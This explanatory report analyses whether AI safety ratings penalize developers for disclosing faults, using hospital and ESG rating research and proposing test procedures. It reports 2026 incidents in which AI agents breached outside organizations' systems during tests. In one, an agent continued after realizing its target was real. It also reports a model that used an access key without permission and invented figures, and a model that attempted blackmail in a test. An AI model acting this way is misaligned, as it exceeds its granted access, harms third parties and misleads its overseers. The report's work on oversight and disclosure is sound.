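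The Foundation Model Transparency Index has a similar gap. Its team asked 23 companies to take part. Seven agreed, half as many as in the previous edition, and the team scored six of the others anyway because of their importance. The remaining ten, including Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia, received no score. One company said its staff were too busy to write a report. xAI and Midjourney also declined to write one and received the lowest scores in the index, so the index penalized them for not taking part but did not penalize Microsoft.

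The team had practical reasons for stopping at 13, since the project took a year. But a company that expects a low score could conclude that it might avoid one by not replying, especially if it is not among the most prominent developers.

### When a developer admits to a danger

The ratings also differ in what they give a developer that admits to having no protection at all. For the security of a model's weights, their rules imply roughly the following:

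| Rating | Says nothing | Describes good protection | Admits to having none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation Model Transparency Index | 0 | 1 point | 1 point |
| White House commitments study | 0 | Up to 3 points | 0 |
| SaferAI | 0% | Up to 100% per criterion | Close to 0% |
| AI Lab Watch | Close to 0% | A higher percentage | Close to 0% |

SaferAI and AI Lab Watch state no general rule for scoring disclosed problems, so the last column is an inference from what they reward. On AI Lab Watch, a developer that discloses problems might also score slightly higher for sharing information about risks.

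Under the last three ratings, a developer with no protection scores about the same whether it admits this or says nothing. Giving silence a zero removes any advantage it would offer over better-protected companies, but doesn't give the developer a reason to admit the problem. An admission could bring bad headlines, lawsuits and perhaps thieves, so the developer would still prefer to say nothing.

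The Foundation Model Transparency Index does provide a reason to confess, but at a price. Its notes for at least 20 indicators award the point to a developer that says it lacks the safeguard or practice in question. A developer could state that:

- no outsider tested its model before release
- it does nothing in post-training to reduce the model's risks
- it doesn't protect the weights from theft
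- it has no risk thresholds for deciding whether to release a model
- nobody inside or outside the company reviews the model before deployment
- it doesn't enforce its rules on acceptable use.

If the developer gave similar answers for the rest of these indicators, it would score 20 points for disclosing extremely reckless practices. That is more than xAI or Midjourney scored on the whole index.

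This makes some sense, because the index claims to measure transparency and such a developer would be transparent. The punishment would come from regulators, customers and journalists, who could use the developer's answers against it. That may be why the example remains hypothetical, at least for OpenAI, which earned its safeguard points by describing the safeguards it had.

The problem arises when people use the index to judge safety. Only ten of its 100 indicators are in the two groups on a model's risks and the measures taken to reduce them. Others cover water use, the languages in the training data and the company's organization chart, for example. DeepSeek ranked in the middle of the index, ahead of xAI and Mistral. It scored 75% for basic information about its model but only 20% for risks. AI Lab Watch ranked DeepSeek last, with 1%.

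## What hospital and corporate ratings show about finding and reporting problems

AI safety ratings are too new and cover too few companies for anyone to measure reliably how a disclosure changes a score. Hospitals and large companies have had public ratings for longer, and researchers have checked some of those ratings against thousands of cases. They asked whether hospitals that look harder for problems get worse scores, whether outsiders can judge a hospital by how many problems it reports, and whether more disclosure makes raters agree about a company.

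### Blood clots after surgery

Blood clots sometimes form in surgical patients' veins and can be fatal if they travel to the lungs. Preventive treatment lowers the risk, so a hospital's clot rate seems a sensible measure of its quality. By 2013, many American quality reports included this rate, and federal programs were about to tie hospitals' payments to it.

But many clots cause no symptoms. *Surveillance or no surveillance for deep venous thrombosis*, a plan for a study of critically ill patients, cites an earlier study of trauma patients who had weekly ultrasound scans. Doctors hadn't suspected 86% of the clots the scans found. A hospital that scanned only patients with symptoms would have missed most of them, and its clot rate would have looked better.

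Bilimoria, Chung and colleagues (2013), in *Evaluation of surveillance bias*, tested whether this distorted hospitals' scores. They used claims to Medicare, the American public insurance program that mainly covers older people, from 2009 and 2010. The claims covered 954,926 discharges from 2,786 hospitals after 11 types of major operation. For each hospital, the researchers counted the scans that can reveal clots, such as ultrasound of the veins and CT of the chest. They then sorted the hospitals into four groups by how often they scanned, and compared clot rates after adjusting for patients' risk:

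| | Quarter that scanned least | Quarter that scanned most |
|---|---|---|
| Scans per 1,000 discharges | 32 | 167 |
| Clots per 1,000 discharges | 5.0 | 13.5 |
| Clots per 100 scans | about 16 | about 8 |

The clot rate rose at every step from the lowest quarter to the highest. Higher clot rates could partly explain the extra scans, since a hospital with more clots would have more patients with symptoms to scan. But those extra scans should then have found clots about as often as the others. The last row, a rough calculation from the other two, suggests that they found clots much less often, as one would expect if these hospitals also scanned patients who were unlikely to have one.

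Bilimoria and colleagues also scored hospitals on size, accreditations and participation in quality programs. The top quarter gave the recommended preventive treatment more often than the bottom quarter (95.5% against 93.3%) but also had more clots (6.4 per 1,000 against 4.8). The scores are an imperfect measure of quality, but a patient who chose a hospital for its low clot rate would, on average, have ended up at one with a lower score.

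These findings don't show that more scanning is always better. Kauffman points out in *More Post-Op VTE Imaging Lowers Hospital Quality Measure* that the researchers didn't examine how much scanning is appropriate for these operations. MDedge, a medical news site, reports that an editor of the journal that published the study also worried that many patients may receive preventive drugs that are unlikely to help them.

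### What became of the clot measure

Two years later, Chung, Ju and colleagues (2015), in *Postoperative Venous Thromboembolism Outcomes Measure*, noted that several studies had demonstrated surveillance bias in the clot-rate measure, and they explored how it might misclassify hospitals. Federal programs nevertheless kept the clot rate in PSI 90, a composite safety score they use for public reporting and payment. Leaving it out would have improved the scores of large hospitals, such as teaching hospitals and major trauma centers, by 8% to 25%.

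The eCQI Resource Center, a US government site for electronic quality measures, lists a newer version of the measure for the 2028 reporting period. It covers surgical patients who develop a clot in the hospital or within 30 days of their first operation. The listing doesn't mean that any program will adopt the measure. Even if one does, hospitals' records will still contain only diagnosed clots.

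This history should worry anyone who designs an AI rating, because critics may be unable to get a flawed count removed from a composite score even when they have good evidence against it.

### Where surveillance bias would affect AI ratings

Suppose two developers have identical models, and each test scenario has a 4% chance of revealing a serious fault. A developer that runs 50 scenarios will find two faults on average, while one that runs five has an 82% chance of finding none. A rater who counts the faults in their system cards would rank the second developer higher.

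A rate from a single fixed test depends less on how much testing a developer does. If Anthropic had run its blackmail scenario ten times as often, the 84% figure would have become more precise, but it wouldn't have tended to rise. Benchmarks that an outsider runs the same way on every model, such as MASK or Gray Swan's tests, also avoid most of the problem. The hospital equivalent would be to give every surgical patient the same scan at every hospital.

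Dividing the number of faults by the number of tests would be a poor correction. In the hospital data, it reverses the bias, because the hospitals that scanned least found about twice as many clots per scan. They presumably scanned only patients who already looked ill. A developer that ran only the tests its staff expected the model to fail would look bad for the same reason.

The comparison between hospitals and AI developers is weaker when it comes to what their tests find. A blood clot can kill a patient even if it has caused no symptoms, whereas a model that resorts to blackmail when testers leave it almost no alternative may never do so in ordinary use. A rater therefore has to judge how much an AI test result matters as well as how thoroughly the developer looked for problems.

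Bilimoria and colleagues warned that surveillance bias in quality measures "might perversely encourage the wrong practices", but their data come from a single period and can't show whether hospitals scanned less to protect their scores. AI developers could face the same incentive not to test.

### Incident reports in English hospitals

A hospital can also look worse because its staff are more willing to report problems. Since 2003, England's National Reporting and Learning System has collected reports of events that harmed patients or could have. Regulators consider how many reports each hospital makes when they assess its safety.

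Howell, Burns and colleagues (2015), in *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?*, examined 5.9 million reports from 148 acute hospital trusts, the public bodies that run general hospitals. About 70% of the incidents had caused no harm. To compare trusts, the researchers took the roughly 400,000 reports from 2011 and calculated each trust's number of reports per 100 admissions. The median was 5.87. They then checked whether this rate rose or fell with other measures of quality and with the answers to a national staff survey:

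| Compared with a trust's reporting rate | Correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Death rate, adjusted for patients' risk | −0.01 | 0.91 |
| Patients' rating of their care | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| Legal claims per bed | −0.15 | 0.12 |
| Staff had seen an incident in the past month | 0.09 | 0.29 |
| Staff said the trust encourages reporting | 0.26 | below 0.01 |
| Staff said the trust punishes people involved in incidents | −0.18 | 0.03 |

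A correlation of 0 means no relationship, and 1 or −1 means a perfect one. The p-value is the chance of seeing a relationship at least as strong as the one observed if there were none.

Trusts that reported many incidents had about the same death rates and patient satisfaction as the rest. Trusts where more surveyed staff had seen incidents didn't clearly report more of them, but trusts that encouraged reporting did. These relationships are weak, and the strongest accounts for only about 7% of the variation between trusts. Still, Howell and colleagues had good reason to conclude that nobody should use reporting rates to assess a hospital's safety.

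The paper's figures don't support the claim in its abstract that trusts with more reports faced significantly fewer legal claims. The p-value is 0.12 for the simple correlation and 0.49 after adjusting for other factors. Trusts with more legal claims reported more incidents that had harmed patients.

Earlier work gives the main result some support. Two years after the system began, Hutchinson and colleagues also found no link between high reporting and poor outcomes, which they attributed to the small number of reports. By 2013 the system was receiving over a million reports a year, and there was still no evidence of a link.

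Underreporting is a likely reason. Howell and colleagues cite a 2007 comparison with patients' case notes, in which the system had captured only 5% of the errors that harmed patients. If two hospitals each make 1,000 harmful errors, but one reports 5% of them and the other 10%, the second will look twice as dangerous.

Totals over time can mislead in the same way. English acute hospitals filed 66,931 reports from 2003 to 2005 and 1,093,091 in a single year by 2013, mostly because more staff were using the reporting system. The recent rise in the AI Incident Database's yearly total could reflect more harm, more reporting or both.

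### What incident counts can tell an AI rater

If AI developers resemble English hospitals, a rater shouldn't mark a developer down for self-reporting many incidents, but also can't assume that the developer is safer. Howell and colleagues expected better hospitals to report more incidents, but they didn't find that.

Reports of the most serious events may be more informative. Trusts that reported more deaths had slightly higher death rates (correlation 0.16, p = 0.05). That's weak evidence, but it makes sense because a hospital can't easily overlook a death. Similarly, a rater could learn more from a company's record of serious incidents that outsiders would probably have noticed than from counting the odd conversations in its system cards.

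In English hospitals, nurses and doctors report problems to a national database, often with some promise of confidentiality. At AI developers, managers decide what goes into a system card, and journalists may write about a disclosed problem the same day. Developers probably have stronger reasons to withhold problems, so the number they publish may be an even worse guide to how many they have.

More reporting also doesn't guarantee improvement. *A Safety-II Perspective on Organisational Learning in Healthcare Organisations* notes that the English system had gathered over four million reports, more than three times as many as an American aviation system that began in 1976. Yet long-term studies had found little evidence that care had become safer. A rating that gives credit for disclosure might get developers to publish more faults without getting them to fix any.

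### Why more facts can divide raters

Many investors use ratings of companies' environmental, social and governance (ESG) performance, but these ratings often conflict. According to *Peer Groups Matter* (2026), which cites a 2018 Wall Street Journal article, one agency's ESG ratings account for only 13% of the variation in another's. For credit ratings, which assess whether a borrower will repay, the figure is nearly 82%.

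Christensen, Serafeim and Sikochi (2019), in *Why is Corporate Virtue in the Eye of The Beholder?*, found that rating agencies disagreed more about companies that disclosed more. They compared ratings from three large agencies, MSCI, Thomson Reuters and Sustainalytics, for 5,637 companies in 69 countries between 2004 and 2016. The data included 30,700 observations, each covering one company in one year. They measured disagreement by putting the ratings on a scale from 0 to 100 and calculating the standard deviation of the scores a company received. They measured disclosure with a separate Bloomberg score for how much ESG data each company published.

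The average disagreement was 12.3 points. When a company's disclosure score rose by one standard deviation, or about 15 points, disagreement rose by 1.41 points, about 11% of that average. This estimate compares each company with itself in other years, so lasting differences between companies can't explain it. Disagreement also rose after countries or stock exchanges made ESG disclosure compulsory, although much of that evidence comes from a few countries.

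The journal version of *Why is Corporate Virtue in the Eye of The Beholder?* reached the same conclusion. Morrison (2021), in *More ESG Disclosure Prompts Greater Variation in ESG Scores*, cites larger figures from a Harvard Business School article, probably about the same research. In that article, raters disagreed 22% to 31% more about a company at the 75th percentile for disclosure than about one at the 25th.

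Christensen and colleagues explain this partly by how raters treat missing information. ESG analysts told the researchers that when one company omits a matter that is important in its industry, they assume it performs badly on that matter. When nearly every company omits it, the analysts assume it is unimportant and give each company an average score. Different raters use similar rules of thumb, so they give similar scores to companies that don't disclose.

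Each rater has to interpret what a company publishes. If the company publishes only the rate of injuries that kept staff off work, all the raters will probably use that number. If it also publishes deaths, lost workdays and compensation claims, they may choose different numbers or weight them differently. They may also disagree about whether a given injury rate is good or bad.

The software company Workday expanded its sustainability report from 54 pages to 98. Thomson Reuters then raised the company's environmental rating, MSCI lowered it and Sustainalytics left it unchanged.

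In a summary for the Principles for Responsible Investment, an investor initiative, Christensen, Serafeim and Sikochi report that raters disagreed less about a company's policies than about its results. Most raters will count a diversity policy in a company's favor, but they need a shared standard to judge the percentage of women the company employs. More disclosure widened disagreement about results in particular.

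AI raters are in a similar position. They can easily agree that a company has published a safety framework, but they will find it harder to agree on what a high blackmail rate in a contrived scenario shows, because one rater may see a dangerous model while another sees an unusually thorough test.

This pattern may also appear in the AI ratings. AI Lab Watch in July 2025 and FLI in July 2026 ranked the six companies they both covered in the same order, except for OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Those two companies publish a great deal, and the raters agreed about the companies that publish little. However, six companies are far too few to establish the pattern, and the two scorecards were a year apart.

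In the ESG data, companies that disclosed more tended to have higher average ratings, but raters also disagreed more about them. That unpredictability might matter to a cautious company. A developer that publishes no safety tests can be fairly sure of an F from anyone who grades its testing, while one that publishes a disturbing result might get a B from one reviewer and a D from another. FLI reduces the role of luck by averaging its reviewers' grades, but a scorecard by one person depends entirely on how that person interprets the result.

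### Studies that found the opposite

Studies differ on whether disclosure increases disagreement among raters. *Does Voluntary ESG Reporting Resolve Disagreement among ESG Rating Agencies?* (Kimbrough, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined American companies and found that raters disagreed less about those that voluntarily issued ESG reports.

*Can Corporate ESG Reports Clear Up ESG Ratings Confusion?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2022) found that raters disagreed less about companies with longer reports and more about those with more positive reports. Raters also agreed more when a third party, especially an accounting firm, had checked the report, and when the company followed an advanced level of a common reporting standard.

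Both teams may be right, because they measured different things. Christensen and colleagues measured how much data companies in many countries disclosed, while Kimbrough and colleagues looked at whether American companies issued a report and, if so, what it was like. Companies that choose to issue a report may also differ from the rest in ways that make them easier to rate.

Kimbrough and three co-authors later reviewed 51 papers in *ESG Rating Disagreement and ESG Disclosure* and concluded that disclosure can reduce disagreement among raters, depending on the disclosure and the institutions around it. That is a reasonable reading of mixed evidence, though the reviewers' own research makes up one side of it. Cheng, Lou and Yang, in *ESG Reporting Divergence*, add that raters disagree more when companies' reports are less alike, and that reports are more alike when companies use the same framework.

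System cards currently resemble the ESG reports that lead raters to disagree. Developers choose their own tests and describe them at very different lengths, and FLI found no mention of independent reviews. If the ESG results also apply to AI, making system cards longer will reduce disagreement among raters less than making them comparable and having them independently checked.

### About ten developers and no agreed count

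The hospital and ESG researchers could separate weak effects from chance because they had many cases. Bilimoria and colleagues had about 700 hospitals in each of their four groups. If a researcher sorted FLI's nine companies into four groups, most would contain two. With 148 hospital trusts, a correlation of about 0.16 is statistically significant by the usual standard. With nine companies, it would have to be about 0.67, so a researcher could detect only a very strong relationship.

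Hospital complications are also much easier to count than faults in an AI system. A rater can divide the number of patients with a diagnosed clot by the number of operations. But a rater could record the network probing, the tunnel and the cryptocurrency mining by Alibaba's agent as one incident or three, and it's unclear whether to divide by models, users, test runs or hours of operation.

Even hospitals have trouble with this. Howell and colleagues recommend defining a few specific incidents more precisely. They point to Hong Kong, where hospitals must report events on a set list, whereas AI raters have no shared list of this kind.

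AI raters rarely find out whether they were right, and this is the hardest difference to overcome. The accounting researcher Aaron Yoon, quoted in Kellogg Insight, describes the same weakness in ESG ratings, which have no clear outcome to test them against. A credit rater eventually learns whether the borrower repaid, and Howell and colleagues could at least compare incident reports with death rates. AI safety raters are mostly concerned with catastrophes that haven't happened, and a reckless developer could avoid one for years.

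## Testing a rating on the agent incidents of 2026

Nine companies are too few for statistical analysis, but a researcher can test a rating by scoring the same company twice, once with its disclosure in the evidence and once without. Several incidents in 2026 suit this comparison well because AI agents from different developers reached other organizations' systems during tests or training, and the public found out in different ways.

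### The procedure

1. Choose problems of similar kind and severity that became public by different routes, such as a developer's announcement, a victim's complaint or a press report.
2. For each problem, note when it happened, when the developer learned of it, when it became public and when the rater stopped collecting evidence.
3. Make a second copy of the evidence without the developer's disclosure.
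4. Score both copies under the rating's published rules, changing nothing else.
5. Compare the scores. If the copy with the disclosure scores lower, the rating penalizes the disclosure.

A tester can easily remove too little from the second copy. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry in a public incident monitor, covers breaches that Anthropic itself had announced. Deleting Anthropic's announcement but keeping this entry would remove the credit for disclosure and leave the deduction in place, which would make disclosing look better than it was. The tester also has to remove press coverage that exists only because of the announcement.

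A third copy, in which a journalist or a victim reveals the problem instead of the developer, shows how much being found out lowers the score. Testers can model it on incidents that outsiders really did expose. The three scores are D with the developer's disclosure, N with no evidence of the problem, and E after an outsider exposes it. When D is below N, the break-even chance of exposure is (N − D) / (N − E), so testers don't need to estimate the credit, deduction and concealment penalty separately.

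### When the companies learned of their cases

Anthropic announced on July 30 that its models had gained unauthorized access to three organizations' systems during security tests. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the earliest incidents date to April, but the company began looking for them only on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar case. It had found all three by the next day and began notifying the organizations on July 27.

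Meta reported one breach on August 5. Google confirmed in September, after a press report, that its models had breached outside systems during a test in May.

The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* notes that Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI all reported incidents months after the fact. Anthropic did report its April incidents months later, but it published its account six days after discovering them. Google may have known about its breaches since May, or it may have discovered them only when a reporter asked, so the months between its test and its confirmation don't show that it hid anything. A rater would have to establish when Google found out before applying a concealment penalty.

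OpenAI had several incidents. In July, its agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) says that OpenAI took a week to realize its own models were responsible, and realized it only after Hugging Face had announced the attack.

The evidence that OpenAI knew and kept quiet is stronger for another incident, in which its agents took over a long-dormant German wiki that spring. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that outside researchers found roughly 17,000 posts there and published their findings on September 4. OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it hadn't disclosed the episode. The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain* cites an earlier Reuters report that OpenAI officials knew about it and chose not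 to disclose it. OpenAI said the activity didn't amount to a security incident and resembled behavior it had already reported.

| Case | When it happened | When the developer learned of it | How it became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's three breaches | From April | July 24 | Anthropic announced them on July 30 |
| Meta's breach | Unclear | Unclear | Meta reported it on August 5 |
| Google's breaches | May | Unclear | A press report, which Google confirmed in September |
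| OpenAI and Hugging Face | July | About a week after the attack | Hugging Face announced the attack, and OpenAI disclosed its role on July 21 |
| OpenAI and the wiki | Spring | Some weeks before September 4 | Outside researchers published a report on September 4 |

The cases aren't perfectly matched. Anthropic stresses that OpenAI's models broke out of a sealed test environment, whereas its own models had internet access by mistake and had been told they didn't. It calls its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". Anthropic has an obvious interest in that distinction, but a tester who accepts it can compare Anthropic's case with other breaches during tests and leave out the Hugging Face attack.

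Outsiders exposed both of the OpenAI cases in the table, and The Business Times adds a third, an intrusion into the software repository RubyGems. These cases don't show that exposure is likely, because a list of known incidents leaves out any that nobody discovered. The two organizations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions, so those breaches might have stayed secret indefinitely without Anthropic's review.

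### What the July grades left out

Anthropic's earliest incidents and Google's May test had happened by FLI's June 3 cutoff, but neither was public yet, so they could not affect the July grades.

These grades show that an incident doesn't lower a company's rating until someone finds it, but not that FLI rewarded concealment, since Anthropic didn't yet know about its breaches and Google may not have known either. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, which involved six runs in total. If a company with the same history had checked a random tenth of its runs, it would have had a 53% chance of finding none of the six. Developers that have reported no breaches may have had none, or may not have done a review like Anthropic's.

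A tester can also use the July edition as the copy of the evidence without the disclosure. Anthropic's July score of 2.66 would then be N, and the tester would ask how the July 30 announcement would have changed it.

### Scoring the breaches under the FLI index

The announcement bears most directly on the incident record in Current Harms and on incident reporting in Information Sharing.

A reviewer might also reconsider Internal Monitoring and Control Interventions, one of four indicators in Existential Safety. The Future of Life Institute uses it to assess whether companies have technical controls to detect and prevent misalignment during internal use. Anthropic admitted that real-time monitoring and a more thorough review of its records could have revealed the problem sooner. It also disclosed that one model continued after recognizing that its target was real.

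With equal weights within each domain, one grade point on these indicators changes the overall score by 0.019, 0.017 and 0.042 respectively. Three hypothetical reviewers might use the announcement as follows:

- A lenient reviewer adds a point for incident reporting and deducts nothing, much as some reviewers praised Alibaba for disclosing its agent's behavior.
- A moderate reviewer adds a point for incident reporting and takes a point off the incident record.
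- A strict reviewer adds nothing, takes two points off the incident record and takes one off internal monitoring.

If an outsider had exposed the breaches after Anthropic had decided to keep them secret, suppose that each reviewer would give no credit for reporting and take one further point off the incident record. The table shows the resulting changes to Anthropic's overall score:

| Reviewer | Anthropic discloses | Nobody discloses | An outsider exposes it | Disclosure pays when the chance of exposure is above |
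|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | +0.017 | 0 | −0.019 | 0% (always) |
| Moderate | −0.002 | 0 | −0.037 | 5% |
| Strict | −0.079 | 0 | −0.097 | 81% |

FLI's published rules allow all three readings, so they don't determine whether the index rewards or penalizes this disclosure. The moderate reviewer may also give the disclosure too much credit, because Anthropic already had the highest grade for Information Sharing and one more report might not have earned it a full point. If the report earned nothing, the moderate reviewer's break-even chance would rise from 5% to 50%.

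The calculation for Google is different because the press reported the breaches before Google confirmed them. Deleting Google's confirmation leaves the press report in the evidence, so the two copies would score almost the same. The moderate reviewer would deduct 0.019 if Google hadn't known about the breaches and 0.037 if it had known and kept quiet. Confirming the report might earn Google a little credit for openness, but far less than announcing the breaches first would have.

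Either deduction would lower Google's score from 2.01 to just below 2.0 and its grade from a C to a C-. Anthropic would keep its C+ under all three reviewers. Google's grade would change because its score started closer to a boundary, but anyone comparing only the letters might think FLI had punished Google for its late confirmation. The test should therefore use the numerical scores.

Another useful test is to score a shortened version of a disclosure. Anthropic could have said only that a faulty test setup had let its models reach three outside organizations. Reviewers would then have had much less to criticize, because they wouldn't have known that one model continued after realizing its target was real. But they also wouldn't have known that the newest model stopped on its own, or that Anthropic was discussing an independent review with METR. If the full account scores lower than the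 short one, the rating discourages detail even if it rewards disclosure.

### The same breaches under a checklist

The Foundation Model Transparency Index would give Anthropic the same score with or without its announcement, because its incident indicators give points for reporting policies, not for accounts of particular breaches. Neither Google's confirmation nor the press report would change Google's score. D, N and E are equal, so the index neither rewards nor penalizes these disclosures.

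In the announcement, Anthropic names a testing company, Irregular, as its partner. But the indicator on outside testing also requires the terms of the testing, which the announcement doesn't give.

SaferAI's scores would stay the same too, because SaferAI now assesses only safety frameworks. Anthropic could raise its score by committing in its framework to review its test records regularly, whether or not the reviews ever found anything.

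### OpenAI's promise to report within days

On September 16, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a framework for tracking, investigating and disclosing behavior that conflicts with a model's intended goals, instructions or safety limits. The framework came with six reports on misalignment the company had observed over the previous six months. In one case, a model used someone's access key without permission and then invented the figures it couldn't find.

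Any employee can flag a possible case, but senior safety staff decide whether to publish it. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes three tracks with different deadlines:

| Type of case | Target for publication |
|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | Six business days |
| Needs a minor investigation | 12 business days |
| Needs a larger investigation | None |

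The last track is for complex cases, particularly those involving other organizations. According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026), OpenAI would have put the Hugging Face attack on this track. So the promise to report within days doesn't cover the cases that outsiders probably most need to know about. A company may need to notify victims and let them repair their systems before it publishes, but Anthropic published within six days of finding its breaches, while it still had one organization to reach.

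OpenAI had been much slower. In ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*, the company calls its earlier disclosures "ad hoc" and says it often waited until it could combine several cases in one report or add them to a system card. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* gives the cases' discovery dates. OpenAI published the case discovered on August 9 after 38 days, the one from July 9 after 69 days, and at least two from May 25 after 114 days.

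Those May cases show how much a disclosure deadline can affect a rating. OpenAI discovered them nine days before FLI stopped collecting evidence for its July edition. A deadline of six business days from discovery would have made them public by June 2, one day before the cutoff. With a 12-business-day deadline, OpenAI could have published them as late as June 10, too late for that edition.

The promise should help OpenAI most on FLI's indicator for serious incident reporting, which covers commitments as well as past reports. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI is also working on ways to report incidents to the US government, which the same indicator covers. A channel for any employee to flag a problem might count slightly toward FLI's indicator on reporting culture.

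Some of this credit may already be in OpenAI's July grade. The contents page of OpenAI's late-May *Frontier Governance Framework* lists a section on external reporting of critical safety incidents. OpenAI had also signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which is another FLI indicator. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* reports that the code already gave companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. OpenAI had said that neither it nor the AI community had a clear standard for reporting misalignment. The wiki episode may have fallen outside the code, since OpenAI didn't consider it a security incident.

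OpenAI could lose marks by keeping the promise. If making the promise raised its incident-reporting indicator by one point, its overall score would rise from 2.28 to about 2.30, right at the threshold for a C+. But reviewers could add each report that followed to the company's incident record, and losing one point there would cancel the gain. A tester should therefore score the promise and the reports separately.

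A rater also shouldn't simply count the reports. OpenAI warns that they describe individual cases and don't show how often its models misbehave. Discovery dates are more useful, because outsiders can use them to check whether the company meets its deadlines. Outsiders can also check whether OpenAI's reports omitted incidents that others exposed, as they omitted the wiki episode.

### What the next edition could show

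The Future of Life Institute (FLI) doesn't appear to have published another edition by early December 2026. It released earlier editions in the summer and around the end of the year, so the next may be close, and it should be the first to cover these incidents. SaferAI last updated its ratings in July, according to FLI's report, and the third edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index came out before the breaches. Gray Swan's tracker, which iAfrica reported on in December, is newer, but neither Anthropic's announcement nor Google's confirmation could change its test results.

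The clearest sign that the next FLI edition penalizes disclosure would be Anthropic losing more in Current Harms for the breaches than it gained in Information Sharing for announcing them. Harsher criticism of Anthropic's breaches than of similar ones at Google would also suggest a penalty, especially if reviewers relied on details that only Anthropic had published. If reviewers deducted no more for the wiki episode than for a comparable incident that a developer had announced itself, the index would seem not to penalize concealment in practice.

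As with earlier editions, a change in the published grades couldn't show whether disclosure helped or hurt a company. FLI could test this better by asking its reviewers to grade both copies of the evidence, with the company's name removed where possible. It would only need to publish the average difference, so individual grades could stay confidential.

Seven reviewers would still be a small sample. If each graded the whole Current Harms domain twice, and the differences between the two grades had a standard deviation of 0.3, the test could reliably detect only a change of about 0.4, or roughly one letter step. The moderate reviewer's one-point deduction changes that domain by 0.11 and would probably go undetected. FLI could avoid this by asking reviewers to grade the affected indicators individually, where the same deduction would be a full point.

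## Designing a rating that does not favor silence

If an AI developer's safety score falls when it publishes problems, the rater can change several parts of the rating's design. Most of these changes fix one flaw but introduce another, so the rater should know in advance how each change can fail and how to recognize the failure.

### Separate scores for openness and safety

The simplest change is to publish separate scores for openness and safety. A developer that reported that its model attempted blackmail in a test would gain on openness and lose on safety, and readers could see both effects. They would also be less likely to mistake an openness score for a safety score.

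But a disclosed problem still lowers the safety score, so a developer that cares mainly about that score, perhaps because customers ask for it, would do better to withhold the result. Many readers also want a single ranking, so somebody will average the two scores or quote whichever suits them. The design may be failing if openness scores rise from year to year while developers report no more serious faults than before.

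Separating the safety score from the disclosure score works better if the safety score uses only evidence that a developer can't withhold, such as outside tests and incidents that other people witnessed. Publishing a fault then lowers neither score. But the rater also ignores some of the best evidence available, such as the blackmail test, which would not have affected Anthropic's safety score.

### A failing mark for not answering

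People often cite CDP, a nonprofit that scores companies on their environmental reporting, as a precedent for failing those that don't answer. CDP has scored companies since 2010, on a scale from D- to A. A company gets into the D range by disclosing, the C range by showing that it understands its effect on the environment, the B range by managing it and the A range by following best practice. To reach a given level, a company must meet what CDP calls the "essential criteria" for that level, however well it answers the other questions.

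The certification firm BSI writes that organizations that don't disclose typically receive an F from CDP, but CDP writes on its own page that companies that miss the deadline "do not receive a score".

A company with no score avoids being ranked, as Mistral did with SaferAI's ranking. CDP's published list also leaves out companies that are appealing their scores, so an appeal can temporarily hide a bad score.

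An AI rater that copies CDP should therefore list every company it approached and publish a failing mark for those that don't respond. It should also give a failing mark for each unanswered question. Otherwise, a company that answers 34 questions but skips the one on deception would lose almost no points.

BSI's advice to companies on the CDP questionnaire shows how the rule can fail. BSI warns that companies lose points for blank fields, because CDP awards many points simply for completing them. It adds that answering "unknown" can cap a score, and recommends a calculated estimate instead. A company can reasonably estimate its carbon emissions, but a developer that has never tested its model for deception has no data to estimate from. If "we haven't tested this" scores as badly as a blank, some developers will write something vague instead, which leaves the rater with fewer blanks but no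 more test results.

CDP also asks some follow-up questions only if a company gives a certain answer to the main question, and doesn't penalize companies for questions that don't apply. In an AI survey, a developer could answer "no" to "Did you test for deception?" and never be asked how often its model deceived people. The "no" has to score at least as badly as the worst answer to the follow-up, or the survey will favor developers that don't test.

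### Marks for repairing a problem

Deducting less for repaired faults encourages developers to repair them, but a developer can claim a repair in one sentence. It may also have trained the model to pass the test that revealed the fault without changing how the model behaves elsewhere.

Anthropic published advice on safety evaluations on November 13, 2026. According to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, the company distinguishes between observational tests, which show how a model behaves, and causal tests, which show whether a particular change altered that behavior. A rater could reduce the deduction only for developers that publish a causal test, giving the failure rate before and after the repair on scenarios that were not used to make it. If the fault returns when an outsider rewords the scenario, the repair probably improved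 only the test result.

Developers may also delay disclosure until they can announce the problem and the fix together. A rater can allow some delay, particularly if criminals could exploit the problem, but should ask when the developer discovered it.

### Lighter deductions for self-reported problems

A fixed credit does little to encourage disclosure of grave problems, but a percentage discount grows with the deduction. With the earlier credit of 0.03 and concealment penalty of 0.06, halving the deduction for self-reported problems has this effect:

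| Full deduction for the problem | Break-even chance of exposure, no discount | Break-even chance, half deduction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 25% | 0% |
| 0.12 | 50% | 17% |
| 0.24 | 70% | 30% |

The rater would have to discount the deduction by 87.5% to bring the last row down to 0%. The score would then barely reflect the most serious faults when their developers admitted them. Someone choosing a model for a hospital needs to know about such a fault no matter who reported it.

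The discount also gives developers a reason to claim they found a problem first. A company that hears about a problem from a journalist could announce it the next morning. The rater should give the discount only if the company reported the problem before an outsider raised it, and should be suspicious if a company's self-reports repeatedly appear a day or two before newspaper articles about the same problems.

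### Adjusting for how hard a developer looked

A rater can reduce surveillance bias by scoring a developer on the highest failure rate that is plausible given the evidence, rather than on the rate the developer observed.

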